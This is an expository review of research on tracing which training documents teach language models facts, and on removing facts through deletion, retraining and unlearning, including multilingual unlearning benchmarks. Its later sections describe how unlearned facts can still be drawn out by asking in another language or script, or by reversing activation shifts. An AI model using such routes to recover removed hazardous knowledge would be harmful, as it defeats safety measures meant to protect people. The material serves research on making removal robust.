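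The first task uses functions with made-up names, each of which always returns one made-up value. For example, f7 returns v7 for any number. For each function, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote up to 50 documents of about 140 words each, in styles such as tutorials, reference pages and software tests. The test question has the form "The output of f7(67) is", which never appears in these documents.

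In some versions, Yu and colleagues added a distractor for every document, a single line such as "The output of g7(12) is v7". The line has the same form as the question and ends in the same answer, but it's about another function, so it isn't evidence about f7.

The second task uses sorting rules. For example, a depot might send a suitcase to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise. The documents give the rule and eight worked cases, and the questions describe new cases in different words, such as "valise" for "suitcase".

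Yu and colleagues measured recall, the share of a fact's documents that a method finds. If 50 documents are about f7, recall is the fraction of them that the method ranks in its top 50. The table gives results for 50 functions without distractors. EK-FAC is a version of the influence formula that approximates the curvature matrix in blocks small enough to invert.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
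|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK with less compression | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If 50 documents teach each fact, deleting the 50 that TRAK ranks highest would remove only three or four of them. Deleting EK-FAC's top 50 would remove 22 or 23, but under the redundancy calculation in the previous section, the model would still have about a 95% chance of learning the fact from the rest.

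However, the decline has other causes besides repetition. The second row shows that TRAK does much better when it compresses gradients to about 127,000 numbers instead of the usual 4,000. Yu and colleagues also kept the length of training roughly constant, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per fact but only four times when there were 50. Having more documents per fact or training on each one fewer times could affect the gradients, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

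Distractors lowered recall even more. TRAK's recall was 0.01 or less however many documents there were, and EK-FAC averaged 0.06. On the sorting rules, which had no distractors, no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

BM25 did well throughout, averaging 0.96 even with distractors, but the benchmark favors methods that match words. A made-up name like f7 appears only in documents about f7, so a search for the name finds exactly the right ones. Real facts are harder to trace this way because many pages name Monet without mentioning his birth, and a passage may give his birthplace but call him only "the painter." Yu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for benchmarks where shared wording helps less.

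### Why the relevant words get lost

To find out why the gradient methods failed, Yu and colleagues split each document's score into contributions from individual tokens. In a document about Monet, the words that link him to Paris, where he was born, may be only a handful of several hundred tokens, so a score averaged over the whole document can hide their contribution. They call this dilution. It also explains why distractors are so harmful. A distractor is only about 12 tokens long, compared with around 240 for a document about a function, so its few relevant tokens count for far more in the average.

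The usual loss makes the problem worse. Suppose the model predicts a token with probability p. The loss on this token is −log p, and its gradient is −∇p/p. The negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), is an alternative loss with the gradient −∇p/(p(1 − p)). It follows that:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the usual one shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of a word. Suppose the trained model predicts "Paris" in the sentence about Monet's birth with 99% probability, and an unusual adjective later in the page with 10%. The usual loss multiplies the contribution of "Paris" by 0.01 and that of the adjective by 0.90. So the better the model has learned a fact, the less the word stating it counts towards the document's score. This is the saturation that Akyürek and colleagues described, here occurring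 at the level of single words.

Yu and colleagues therefore computed the document gradients with the negative log-odds, which removes the factor of 1 − p, and scored each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all its tokens.

The two corrections work best together. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, a simple comparison of gradients with no adjustment for curvature had a recall of 0.01. Scoring only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all the tasks, using both corrections raised average recall by between 35 and 72 percentage points. The sorting rules remained difficult, and EK-FAC's average recall on them rose only from 0.19 to 0.55.

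So the gradients contained much more information about the source than the standard scores showed. But someone still has to choose how many tokens to count, and the best number was larger for the sorting rules than for the functions. Yu and colleagues could see which choices worked because they knew which documents were the right ones, but a developer with a real corpus doesn't know this.

### Retraining after the corrections

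To see whether better scores lead to better deletions, Yu and colleagues repeated the removal test with 50 of FTRACE's real facts. They used each method to choose 2,000, 5,000 or 11,522 training examples to delete, then fine-tuned the 300-million-parameter mT5 again on the rest. The largest number is how many examples were labelled as stating one of the 50 facts, and is 0.7% of the training data. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from the control that answered 86% of the questions correctly. The last column gives the accuracy remaining after the largest deletion, calculated by subtracting the fall from 86%.

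| How the examples were chosen | 2,000 deleted | 5,000 deleted | 11,522 deleted | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 9 | 10 | 8 | 78% |
| TRAK with log-odds | 13 | 28 | 40 | 46% |
| EK-FAC, original | 13 | 25 | 30 | 56% |
| EK-FAC with both corrections | 20 | 32 | 46 | 40% |
| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 71% |
| Labels | 4 | 4 | 9 | 77% |

TRAK has no top-ten version because its compression mixes the tokens. Its original score did much worse here than in Park and colleagues' experiment, partly because the baseline was stricter and perhaps also because Yu and colleagues used one model, while Park and colleagues averaged over several. The results for BM25 and the labels are less precise because they come from one to three retraining runs each, compared with eight for the gradient methods.

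The corrections help. At the largest deletion, they make TRAK's effect about five times as large and increase EK-FAC's by half. Most of EK-FAC's gain came from the log-odds, since its fall was already 44 points without the top-ten rule.

Even after the most effective deletion, the model answered about 40% of the questions, nearly half as many as the control. The result is useful for learning which data a model depends on, but the method fails as a way to keep a dangerous fact out of a model.

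Forgetting the 50 facts also probably doesn't explain all of the 46-point fall. EK-FAC's deletions contained only 28% of the examples labelled as stating those facts, while BM25's contained 76% and lowered accuracy far less. Yu and colleagues also tested 5,797 other facts with the same relations as the 50, such as other people's birthplaces. Accuracy on these fell by about 14 points after EK-FAC's deletions, but by only 2 after BM25's and 1 after deleting the labelled examples. Accuracy on facts with other relations barely changed.

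Yu and colleagues conclude that some of the highest-ranked examples teach the model how to answer a type of question. Deleting these examples makes the model worse at naming birthplaces in general, including Monet's. The drop on the 50 target facts was about three times as large as this side effect, so the deletions were partly specific. But a developer who used such deletions to remove one fact would also remove some related facts, and could easily mistake a general loss of skill for the removal of the fact.

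The last row of the table is the most troubling for removal by tracing. After every labelled statement of the 50 facts was deleted, as a perfect search for statements would allow, the model could still answer about 77% of the questions. This doesn't prove that the facts would survive the deletion of all their sources, because the labels are incomplete and the model may have partly learned the facts in pretraining.

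The tests with invented facts avoid this problem, but their setting is quite unlike ordinary pretraining. The fine-tuning in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark was so intense that it damaged the model's other knowledge. On a general exam where the original model scored 49.5%, the fine-tuned versions that Yu and colleagues tested scored between 19.7% and 33.9%. *DataDignity* (2026), a tracing benchmark covering nine models, also introduces its fabricated encyclopedia articles in an extra round of training after pretraining. In ordinary pretraining, a model encounters a fact about Monet scattered over billions of words and mixed with everything else it is learning.

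The questions in Yu and colleagues' benchmark also have one-token answers, like "v7" or "Birch", so they don't test whether a method can trace a longer answer, such as a procedure for making a toxin. The steps of a procedure might come from different documents, and a method that can trace one token may not be able to trace every step.

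## Repeating pretraining without the documents that carry a fact

The removal tests by Park and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning data, so their models could still use what they had learned in pretraining. Repeating pretraining without the relevant documents avoids this problem. It also doesn't rely on an accurate influence estimate, because the developer checks what the new model can do.

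Deleting documents that name both the subject and the object of a fact makes models worse at recalling it. But in the most carefully controlled of these experiments, the models still did far better than guessing.

### From scratch or from a checkpoint

Researchers repeat pretraining either from scratch or from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Training from scratch starts with random parameters and goes through the whole edited collection. Restarting from a checkpoint repeats only the next stretch of training with edited data. A restart also requires the optimizer state (the running averages that determine the size of each adjustment) and a record of the document order. The developers of OLMo, a family of open models, publish all of this, so both restart experiments described here use OLMo models.

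Researchers often restart training from a checkpoint because full runs take so long. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024; a different team from the one that built TrackStar) needed about three days on eight A100 processors for 2,500 training steps of 4 million tokens each. Their latest checkpoint came after 1.5 trillion tokens of training. Repeating the training up to that point at their speed would take about fourteen months on the same machine for each deletion tested.

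Restarting from a checkpoint shows only whether one stretch of text taught the model the fact at that point in training. It doesn't show whether a finished model would know the fact if the documents had been missing from the start, because the restarted model keeps everything it learned before the checkpoint. The Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues has a similar design, since most of its models start from one already pretrained in English.

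### Deleting 30% of a corpus

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test that involved training from scratch. The paper counts a document as relevant to a question if it mentions both the question's main entity and the answer. If the question is where Dante was born, every document that mentions both Dante and Florence is relevant. Deleting such documents is called co-occurrence removal.

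The criterion for relevance is rough. In a manual check of one document counted as relevant for each of 300 trivia questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. But the number of relevant documents predicted accuracy well. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with ten thousand.

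This could be a coincidence if questions about rare facts are also harder for other reasons. To find out, they ran an experiment:

1. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web pages.
2. They sorted trivia questions into groups by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and drew 100 questions from each group.
3. They deleted every relevant document for all of these questions, which removed about 30% of C4.
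4. They trained a second model from scratch on the rest and asked both models the same questions.

The two models performed about equally badly on questions with few relevant documents, but the second model was much worse on questions with many. Deleting nearly all the direct evidence for a common fact therefore has a large effect.

The experiment is less informative about how completely the facts disappeared. Kandpal and colleagues report the accuracy gap between the two models, but a developer removing a fact would care more about how often the second model still got it right. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. They tried to account for this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a weaker model would do worse on those questions too. A third model, trained without a random 30% of C4, would separate the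 effect of deleting those documents from the effect of training for fewer steps.

The amount of text deleted is itself a problem. The experiment removed almost a third of the corpus to eliminate the support for a few hundred trivia answers, and most of the deleted documents probably didn't even state the answer. Choosing a different corpus wouldn't help much, because a fact that is common in one collection is usually common in others. Across five collections, including Wikipedia, the rank correlations between the counts of relevant documents were 0.87 to 0.97.

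### Replacing documents partway through pretraining

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made much smaller changes and controlled them more tightly. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and facts from ParaRel, a dataset of subject-relation-object triples. The models had to pick the right object from a list of candidates.

They first found when the original model had learned each fact. A fact counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model answered correctly, if it kept answering correctly at later checkpoints, up to step 10,000 for the smaller model and step 30,000 for the larger one. This rule excludes many lucky guesses. Most of the facts that met the rule were learned within the first 3,000 or 4,000 steps.

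For the facts learned at a given checkpoint, the researchers repeated the training from the previous checkpoint to that one. They replaced every document that mentioned both a fact's subject and its object with an unrelated document from the next stretch of training. In over 96% of cases, the replacement had the same number of tokens. The other documents, their order, the optimizer state and the learning rate stayed the same. In a second, more drastic version, they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object.

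| Model | Steps repeated | Facts targeted | Documents replaced (both names) | Documents replaced (either name) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1,500–2,000 | 121 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1B | 2,500–3,000 | 367 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7B | 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7B | 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

They compared the results with a majority baseline, which always picks the most common object for the relation, such as "English" for any question about someone's language. Replacing the documents that contained both names lowered accuracy in all four cases. But accuracy remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline, so the models still learned many of the facts from a stretch of training in which no document contained both names. Replacing the documents that contained either name stopped the models from learning the facts at all.

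Accuracy on all the other ParaRel facts, which served as a control, barely changed, whereas Yu and colleagues' most effective deletions also made the model worse at other people's birthplaces. Nadkarni and colleagues also tried replacement documents that expressed the same kind of relation between other entities, and the effect was about the same as with random replacements. If the original documents had mainly taught the model how to answer questions of that type, these replacements should have preserved more of its accuracy.

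They also tried the reverse, moving documents with both names from the next stretch of training into the current one. The models then learned some but not all of the facts earlier than they otherwise would have.

Even the complete suppression shows only that the models had not learned the facts by the next checkpoint, where the experiment ends. Ordinary training would continue for many thousands of steps and keep supplying documents about the same entities, so the models might well have learned the facts a little later.

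### Exam questions and run-to-run noise

Much of a model's knowledge can't be expressed as a pair of names. For this knowledge, Nadkarni and colleagues used three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and two science tests, OpenBookQA and SciQ. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 documents ranked highest by either BM25 or DPR, a search method that compares learned numerical representations of texts instead of their words. This replaced 3.5% to 21.3% of the documents in the stretch, depending on the test. The table gives accuracy on the targeted questions, averaged over three runs.

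| Test | Model | Original data again | BM25's documents replaced | DPR's documents replaced | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| SciQ | 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| SciQ | 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

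On MMLU, replacing the documents BM25 retrieved removed about two-thirds of the 7-billion-parameter model's advantage over the baseline, but less than a quarter of the smaller model's. In every case, replacing BM25's documents had a larger effect than replacing DPR's.

The selection rule ensured that the original model had answered all of these questions correctly at this point in training. When Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same steps from the same checkpoint, with the same documents in the same order, the new models got only 78% to 90% of them right (the "original data again" column). They attribute the difference to noise from spreading the computation over many processors, and say the noise can't be eliminated.

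For facts that a model is only just learning, chance alone can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. The experiments that tried to speed up learning used questions that the original model got wrong at one checkpoint and right at the next. In repeated runs on unchanged data, the models already answered 12% to 21% of these questions correctly at the earlier checkpoint.

As in Park and colleagues' test, the apparent loss therefore depends on the baseline. After the BM25 replacement, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 35 points below the original model's 100% on OpenBookQA, but only 13 points below the repeated runs. Some of the smaller effects in the table are hard to distinguish from noise. Replacing the documents DPR retrieved lowered the same model's score by 8 points, but that score covers only 50 questions, and the runs on unchanged data had a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

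Kandpal and colleagues trained only one model with the deleted documents and one without, so they could not measure this noise directly. It probably affects their results less, because facts with thousands of supporting documents are less likely to be close to the threshold of being learned. But training from scratch usually adds other sources of variation, such as different starting parameters.

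### Adding invented facts

Researchers can avoid having to find every document that states a fact by adding a fact that is not already in the training data. Chang, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars led by a politician called Zorgon. They inserted these passages into OLMo's pretraining data and resumed training from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The model trained on 40 of the passages once, on another 40 ten times in identical wording, and on the last 40 ten times in different wording, with repetitions 100 steps apart. Ordinary training then continued for another 1,500 steps.

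The researchers tracked the probability the model gave to the correct endings of test sentences. Some sentences were copied from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements. The probability jumped after each exposure to the passages, then declined until the next one. It rose most for the copied sentences and least for those that required combining statements. The model therefore seems to learn a fact gradually, losing part of each gain while it trains on other text.

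Individual gains didn't grow as pretraining went on, but they were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. Identical repetitions produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and by the end of the experiment both had raised the probabilities by similar amounts. With paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on exact ones. Deleting exact duplicates may therefore do little to weaken a fact that also appears in other wordings.

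Forgetting slowed over time. The 7-billion-parameter model lost between 14% and 26% of its original gain in log probability with each tenfold increase in steps since the last exposure. The fitted curves imply that about a third of the gain remained after 1,000 steps. If extended, the curves reach zero somewhere between 70 billion and just over a trillion tokens after the last exposure. That is a long extrapolation, since the model trained on only about 6 billion tokens after that exposure.

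Chang, Park and colleagues infer that there is a learnability threshold. If a fact comes up so rarely that the model loses each gain before the next exposure, the model will never learn it, however long training lasts. This would make removal easier than the toy model of redundancy suggests, because the toy model doesn't account for forgetting.

For example, suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens, the threshold is one exposure per 100 billion tokens, and the documents about a fact are evenly spaced. The model would then need about a hundred of them to learn the fact. If ten thousand documents give Monet's birthplace, the developer would have to find and delete about 9,900 of them, or 99%, compared with 9,994 in the toy model.

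The threshold is very uncertain. When Chang, Park and colleagues cut the amount of text per training step to a sixteenth, the projected point of total loss fell to between 2 and 9 billion tokens. They warn that the threshold probably varies between facts, partly because related facts in the data may help. They measured probabilities rather than whether the model could state the fact, so it isn't clear how large a gain is enough.

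### Explaining the answers that survive

Models kept learning facts even without the documents that contained both names. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned them from earlier parts of training, from other names for the same entities, or from chains of documents such as the two pages about Monet's baptism. They leave these explanations for later experiments, but the existing results provide some evidence about each.

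Earlier training is a plausible source because the ParaRel experiments repeated only the last 5% to 25% of the steps the model had taken so far. If these models forget roughly as Chang, Park and colleagues measured, they would still have kept much of the benefit of earlier documents. The comparison is loose because those measurements began far later in training, at about 170 billion tokens.

However, earlier training can't be the whole explanation. Replacing every document that contained either name left the earlier training untouched, yet accuracy fell to the baseline, so accuracy must also have depended on something in the repeated stretch. The exam results don't fit a simple version of this explanation either. For MMLU, the larger model had done 93% of its training before the repeated stretch and the smaller model 67%, so the larger one should have kept more of its accuracy. It kept only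 about a third of its advantage over the baseline, while the smaller model kept more than three-quarters. This is weak evidence because the models and questions differed in other ways.

Nadkarni and colleagues had already trained the smaller model from scratch for 10,000 steps to get more frequent checkpoints. They could settle the question fairly directly by repeating that run with the documents replaced from the first step. If accuracy fell to the baseline, earlier documents would be the likely reason that facts survived in the shorter experiment.

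Another plausible explanation is that the search missed some statements of the fact. The search matched exact names, so it would miss a page containing "the painter was born in Paris" but not Monet's name. The more drastic replacement would catch this page because the page mentions Paris. It would also catch both pages about the baptism, so its success is consistent with either missed statements or chains of documents.

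Kandpal and colleagues provide some evidence that documents with only one of the names don't teach the fact by themselves. When a question's two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning just one of them no longer predicted whether the model could answer. If that holds for OLMo 2, the drastic replacement probably worked by removing hidden statements and chains, or by keeping the model from learning much about the entities. The second possibility is a concern because this replacement changed between 28% and 53% of the tokens in the stretch. A model that has barely encountered Monet may fail to name his birthplace because it knows little about him, rather than because the text conveying that fact was removed.

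For the exam questions, a longer list of search results probably wouldn't have helped. Exploratory runs with 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 gave almost the same results. The problem may be that the search methods find text on the right topic more reliably than text that contains the answer. Nadkarni and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge the highest-ranked documents, along with a random sample of those containing both names. Depending on the dataset and method, it judged that 10% to 61% contained enough information to answer the question. Its judgments agreed only moderately with those of humans.

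Some of the surviving accuracy could also come from guessing that the majority baseline doesn't capture. ParaRel includes facts such as "Ferrari 365 is a product of Ferrari", where the name reveals the answer. This probably isn't the main explanation, because the models got the targeted facts wrong at earlier checkpoints, when the names were just as informative.

### Choosing what to delete

None of these experiments used gradient-based traces to choose the documents. Kandpal and colleagues matched entities. Nadkarni and colleagues used exact names, BM25 and DPR, and suggested adding influence functions. It is therefore unclear whether the advantage that corrected gradient methods had in fine-tuning would also hold in pretraining. Experiments that leave out a whole hazardous topic don't need to trace each fact, but they delete text by subject rather than by fact.

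Two recent resources would make such a test easier, though neither includes a removal experiment. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained twelve models with up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and labelled the entities mentioned in every passage. The labels cover indirect mentions, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, and distinguish the team from the city of Buffalo. In a test on 1,000 entities, searching by label found more correct passages than searching by name for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the kind of name search. At least 97% of the passages found by label were correct, but the share fell to 27% for a name search that included alternative names and ignored capitals.

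With these labels, a researcher could delete every labelled passage that mentions both Monet and Paris, including those that call him "the painter", and see how much knowledge remains after this more complete deletion. Training from scratch also takes relatively little compute, because the corpus has only 3.6 billion tokens, about 0.09% of what OLMo 2 trained on. The largest models answer only 7.4% of the questions in PopQA, which mostly covers rare facts, but they answer 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together, which is enough to make the test worthwhile. The main drawback is that English Wikipedia contains far fewer copies and rewordings of a fact than the web does, so a deletion that works on Wikipedia might fail on a typical pretraining corpus.

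In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched a larger collection, the 97 million educational web pages used to train a family of small models called nanochat. For each of about 14,000 questions, they took BM25's top 100 pages, kept those containing the answer, and had another language model check whether the surrounding text answered the question. About 70% of the questions had at least one such page.

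Their results include something close to a removal test. On questions from Google searches, a 1.9-billion-parameter model answered correctly 19.6% of the time when they found a supporting page and 0.8% when they didn't. On questions based on Wikipedia passages, the figures were 11.4% and 1.5%. This suggests that models rarely produce an answer that their training data doesn't state, at least when they write it out instead of choosing from a list. But they didn't delete any documents, and the unsupported questions may be harder in other ways. For example, one asks who won "last year's" women's college basketball championship without giving the year.

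Gu and colleagues' lists are also incomplete for common facts, because they contain at most 100 pages per question. The lists would be more useful for removing rare facts, if the model had learned those facts.

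## Facts that survive in other languages, code and structured data

Kandpal and colleagues and Nadkarni and colleagues searched English text for English names, so their deletions would have missed a Persian page about Monet or a database record that identifies him and Paris only by number. A model might learn the fact from these sources and repeat it in English, or give it when asked in Persian. Experiments with several languages have found both effects, though their size varies a lot. Few experiments have measured the effect of code and structured data.

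### Deleting 500 facts from Persian text

Oji and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took a model with 572 million parameters, already trained on 187 billion tokens of English, and continued its pretraining on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web pages. They repeated this Persian stage several times, editing 500 facts out of the Persian text in different ways. Each version also trained on about 8 billion more tokens of English and code, to help the model keep what it had learned. They didn't edit the English text, so the model could still know the facts from English.

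The 500 facts form a collection called SIFT, with 25 facts for each of 20 relations, such as capital, occupation and place of death. Most of the subjects (386 facts) are known around the world, and the rest (114 facts) come from the Persian-speaking world. For each fact, Oji and colleagues listed the forms a name can take, such as "Picasso" for "Pablo Picasso", along with alternative Persian spellings. They then edited the Persian text in four ways:

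- Co-occurrence removal deleted every sentence that contained both the subject and the object of a fact.
- Subject removal deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject.
- Subject replacement swapped those sentences for neutral ones that named the subject but gave no hint of the fact.
- Random removal, the control, deleted about as much text as subject removal but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an object.

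The table gives accuracy on the Persian questions, with hard wrong answers (such as other cities in the same region) and with random ones.

| Persian training text | Text removed | Accuracy, hard wrong answers | Accuracy, random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the English model) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Full | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Random removal | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Co-occurrence removal | 0.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
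| Subject removal | 8.5% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Subject replacement | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.2% |

Removing sentences at random made no real difference, so the other drops must come from which sentences were removed, not how many. With hard wrong answers, the model given the full Persian text scored 20.6 points higher than the English model. Co-occurrence removal eliminated only a third of that advantage, while subject removal eliminated about 70%.

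The accuracy left after co-occurrence removal could have transferred from English or come from Persian sentences that the search missed. Oji and colleagues argue that missed sentences explain much of it, because accuracy was lower after subject removal, even though the same English knowledge was available. They also tested each model in Persian on the facts it got wrong in English, since it could hardly have transferred those from English. The model still got 30.1% of these right after co-occurrence removal but 24.4% after subject removal, almost the same as the English model's 24.1%.

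They suspect that the missed evidence is spread across sentences, as when one sentence names Monet and the next gives his birthplace. Their procedure also split sentences longer than 300 characters, which could have separated some subjects from their objects.

The argument is plausible but rests on small numbers, 71 facts (30.1%) against 59 (24.4%). Subject removal may also weaken transfer itself, because a model that never sees Monet's name in Persian script is unlikely to connect it with the English name. To test this, subject replacement kept the names in the text, and accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. However, when the test used questions instead of sentences to complete, subject replacement did 2.9 points better than subject removal. So it isn't clear how much of the gap between co-occurrence removal and subject removal comes from missed evidence and how much from unfamiliar names.

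### How much crosses over from English

After subject removal, the model answered 258 of the 500 questions correctly in English, and it got 103 of those facts (39.9%) right in Persian. The English model, which was only guessing in Persian, got 27.5% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian. The difference is about 32 of the 258 facts, or one in eight. Knowledge does transfer between these two languages, but only a little, at least in a model of this size.

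Whether a model can answer in Persian using facts learned from English depends heavily on how often the English text mentions the subject. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, accuracy in Persian was close to guessing even when the model knew the fact in English. For subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions, accuracy was 46% to 51%. Persian text still made a big difference for subjects with 1 to 10 million English mentions. The model trained on the full Persian text got 82% right, compared with 51% after subject removal.

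Persian-related subjects fit this pattern. They had a median of 284 English mentions, compared with 196,000 for the other subjects. Of the facts the model had learned in English, 25.0% transferred for Persian-related subjects and 41.5% for the others. But the 25.0% represents only six of 24 facts.

A developer is more likely to have the opposite problem, where the English text has been thoroughly cleaned but the fact remains in smaller languages. If frequency works the same way in that direction, an obscure fact that survives on a few Persian pages would rarely show up in English answers, but one as common as Monet's birthplace might, because many pages in other languages give it. Facts may also transfer more between languages that share a script than between English and Persian. Oji and colleagues cite a comparison of existing models in which larger ones recalled more facts overall but were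 not much better at transferring them between languages. Nobody has yet repeated the deletion experiment with a large model.

### Unlearning in one language and asking in another

Developers often can't afford to retrain, so they are more likely to trace a fact with an English query, collect English documents as the forget set, and update the existing model. Several studies from 2026 tested whether such an update also removes the fact in other languages. Most of them used translations of TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. The researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, make it unlearn a few of them, and then ask it about those few. The facts are new to the model, as in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, but the model learns them in fine-tuning instead of pretraining.

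Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, ran the largest of these studies, with 174 combinations of language and script. They fine-tuned three families of models in 27 languages, one language at a time, and then unlearned part of the material in the same language. For each test language, they calculated how much access to the facts remained:

R = (p_unlearned − p_retrained) / (p_original − p_retrained)

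Here p is the average probability of the right answer, and the retrained model never saw the forget set. If the original model gives the answer a probability of 0.90, the retrained model 0.10 and the unlearned model 0.30, then R is 0.25, and the method has removed 75% of the access. For a fair comparison, each method was stopped when it had removed 95% of the access in the language used for unlearning.

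The table gives results for three methods. GradDiff makes the right answers less likely on the forget set while training normally on the retain set. SimNPO treats the forget set's answers as ones the model should avoid, and RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of the forget set.

| Measure | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, same language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
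| Removed, question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removed, question and answer in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

The averages look fairly good, but someone who wants a removed fact can ask in the language where removal worked worst. In that language, RMU left three-quarters of the model's access to the facts. The most resistant languages were mostly those with little training text, but they also included Russian and Chinese. GradDiff's 110.5% means that it made the answers less likely than they would be in a model retrained without them.

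These percentages also apply to very different amounts of knowledge. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 in the original language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both the question and the answer were, which left much less to remove in that last case.

A fact unlearned in one script can survive in another, even within the same language. Skow and colleagues used Hindi questions in Latin letters to unlearn facts, and kept the answers in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. For one question about an author's genre, the probability of the right answer fell from 54% to under 0.1%. But when they asked the same question in Devanagari, it fell only from 98% to 96%.

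Unlearning in every language would close more of these gaps, but in the experiments it also did more damage to other facts and to the model's writing. The alternative tested was to unlearn in three languages out of six. The best choices of three left 20% to 46% of the access in the other languages, and the worst left 30% to 66%. COVER, a method for choosing the languages, uses harmless text to estimate which ones the model represents similarly. It reduced the remaining access by 8% to 27% compared with an average choice. This is not nearly enough for a dangerous fact, since about a quarter of the models' written answers still gave the fact in full.

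### When the languages of learning and unlearning differ

A developer may not know in which language a model learned a fact. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, studied this case by fine-tuning models in one of five languages and then unlearning two authors in each of the five. They trained the models to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by whether they matched its meaning. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on questions in the language in which it learned the facts.

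| Facts learned in | Score before | Change after unlearning in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning worked well in the language in which the model had learned a fact, but usually poorly in other languages. Unlearning in English had no effect on facts learned in Chinese, but it cut the score for facts learned in Turkish by more than half. Turkish uses the same alphabet as English but is unrelated to it, while Russian is related to English but uses a different alphabet. Xiang and colleagues conclude that both script and language family matter, and that unlearning works better when done in languages with a lot of pretraining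 text, especially English. However, these influences are hard to separate with only five languages.

The Turkish result is odd because unlearning in English did a lot of damage in Turkish, even though the model had scored only 11 on the same facts when asked in English. A second experiment helps explain this. A model that had learned the facts in English scored 11 on German questions, but 61 points more when told to answer those questions in English. It could understand the question and find the fact, but not express the answer in German. Testing it with both questions and answers in German would therefore suggest that it barely knows the facts.

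Xiang and colleagues also found that the model's early and middle layers, where the languages share much of their representation, changed little during unlearning. They measured how unlearning a different group of authors shifted the model's internal activations, then subtracted this shift while the model answered questions about the original group. This recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, another model. They tuned the strength of the correction on the same facts they were trying to recover, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to what an attacker would typically achieve.

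### Why the findings differ

In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning mostly affected the language in which they did it. Their model, Aya-Expanse 8B, had learned every fact in ten languages, so unlearning the English version left nine others, much as deleting one document leaves the other copies of a fact. For example, the model had learned that an invented author won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. After unlearning in English, it made up a different prize when asked in English but still named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. Skow and colleagues taught each of their main models the facts in only one language, so there were no separate copies in other languages. The ten-language model is the better guide to a famous fact like Monet's birthplace, which appears in training documents in many languages.

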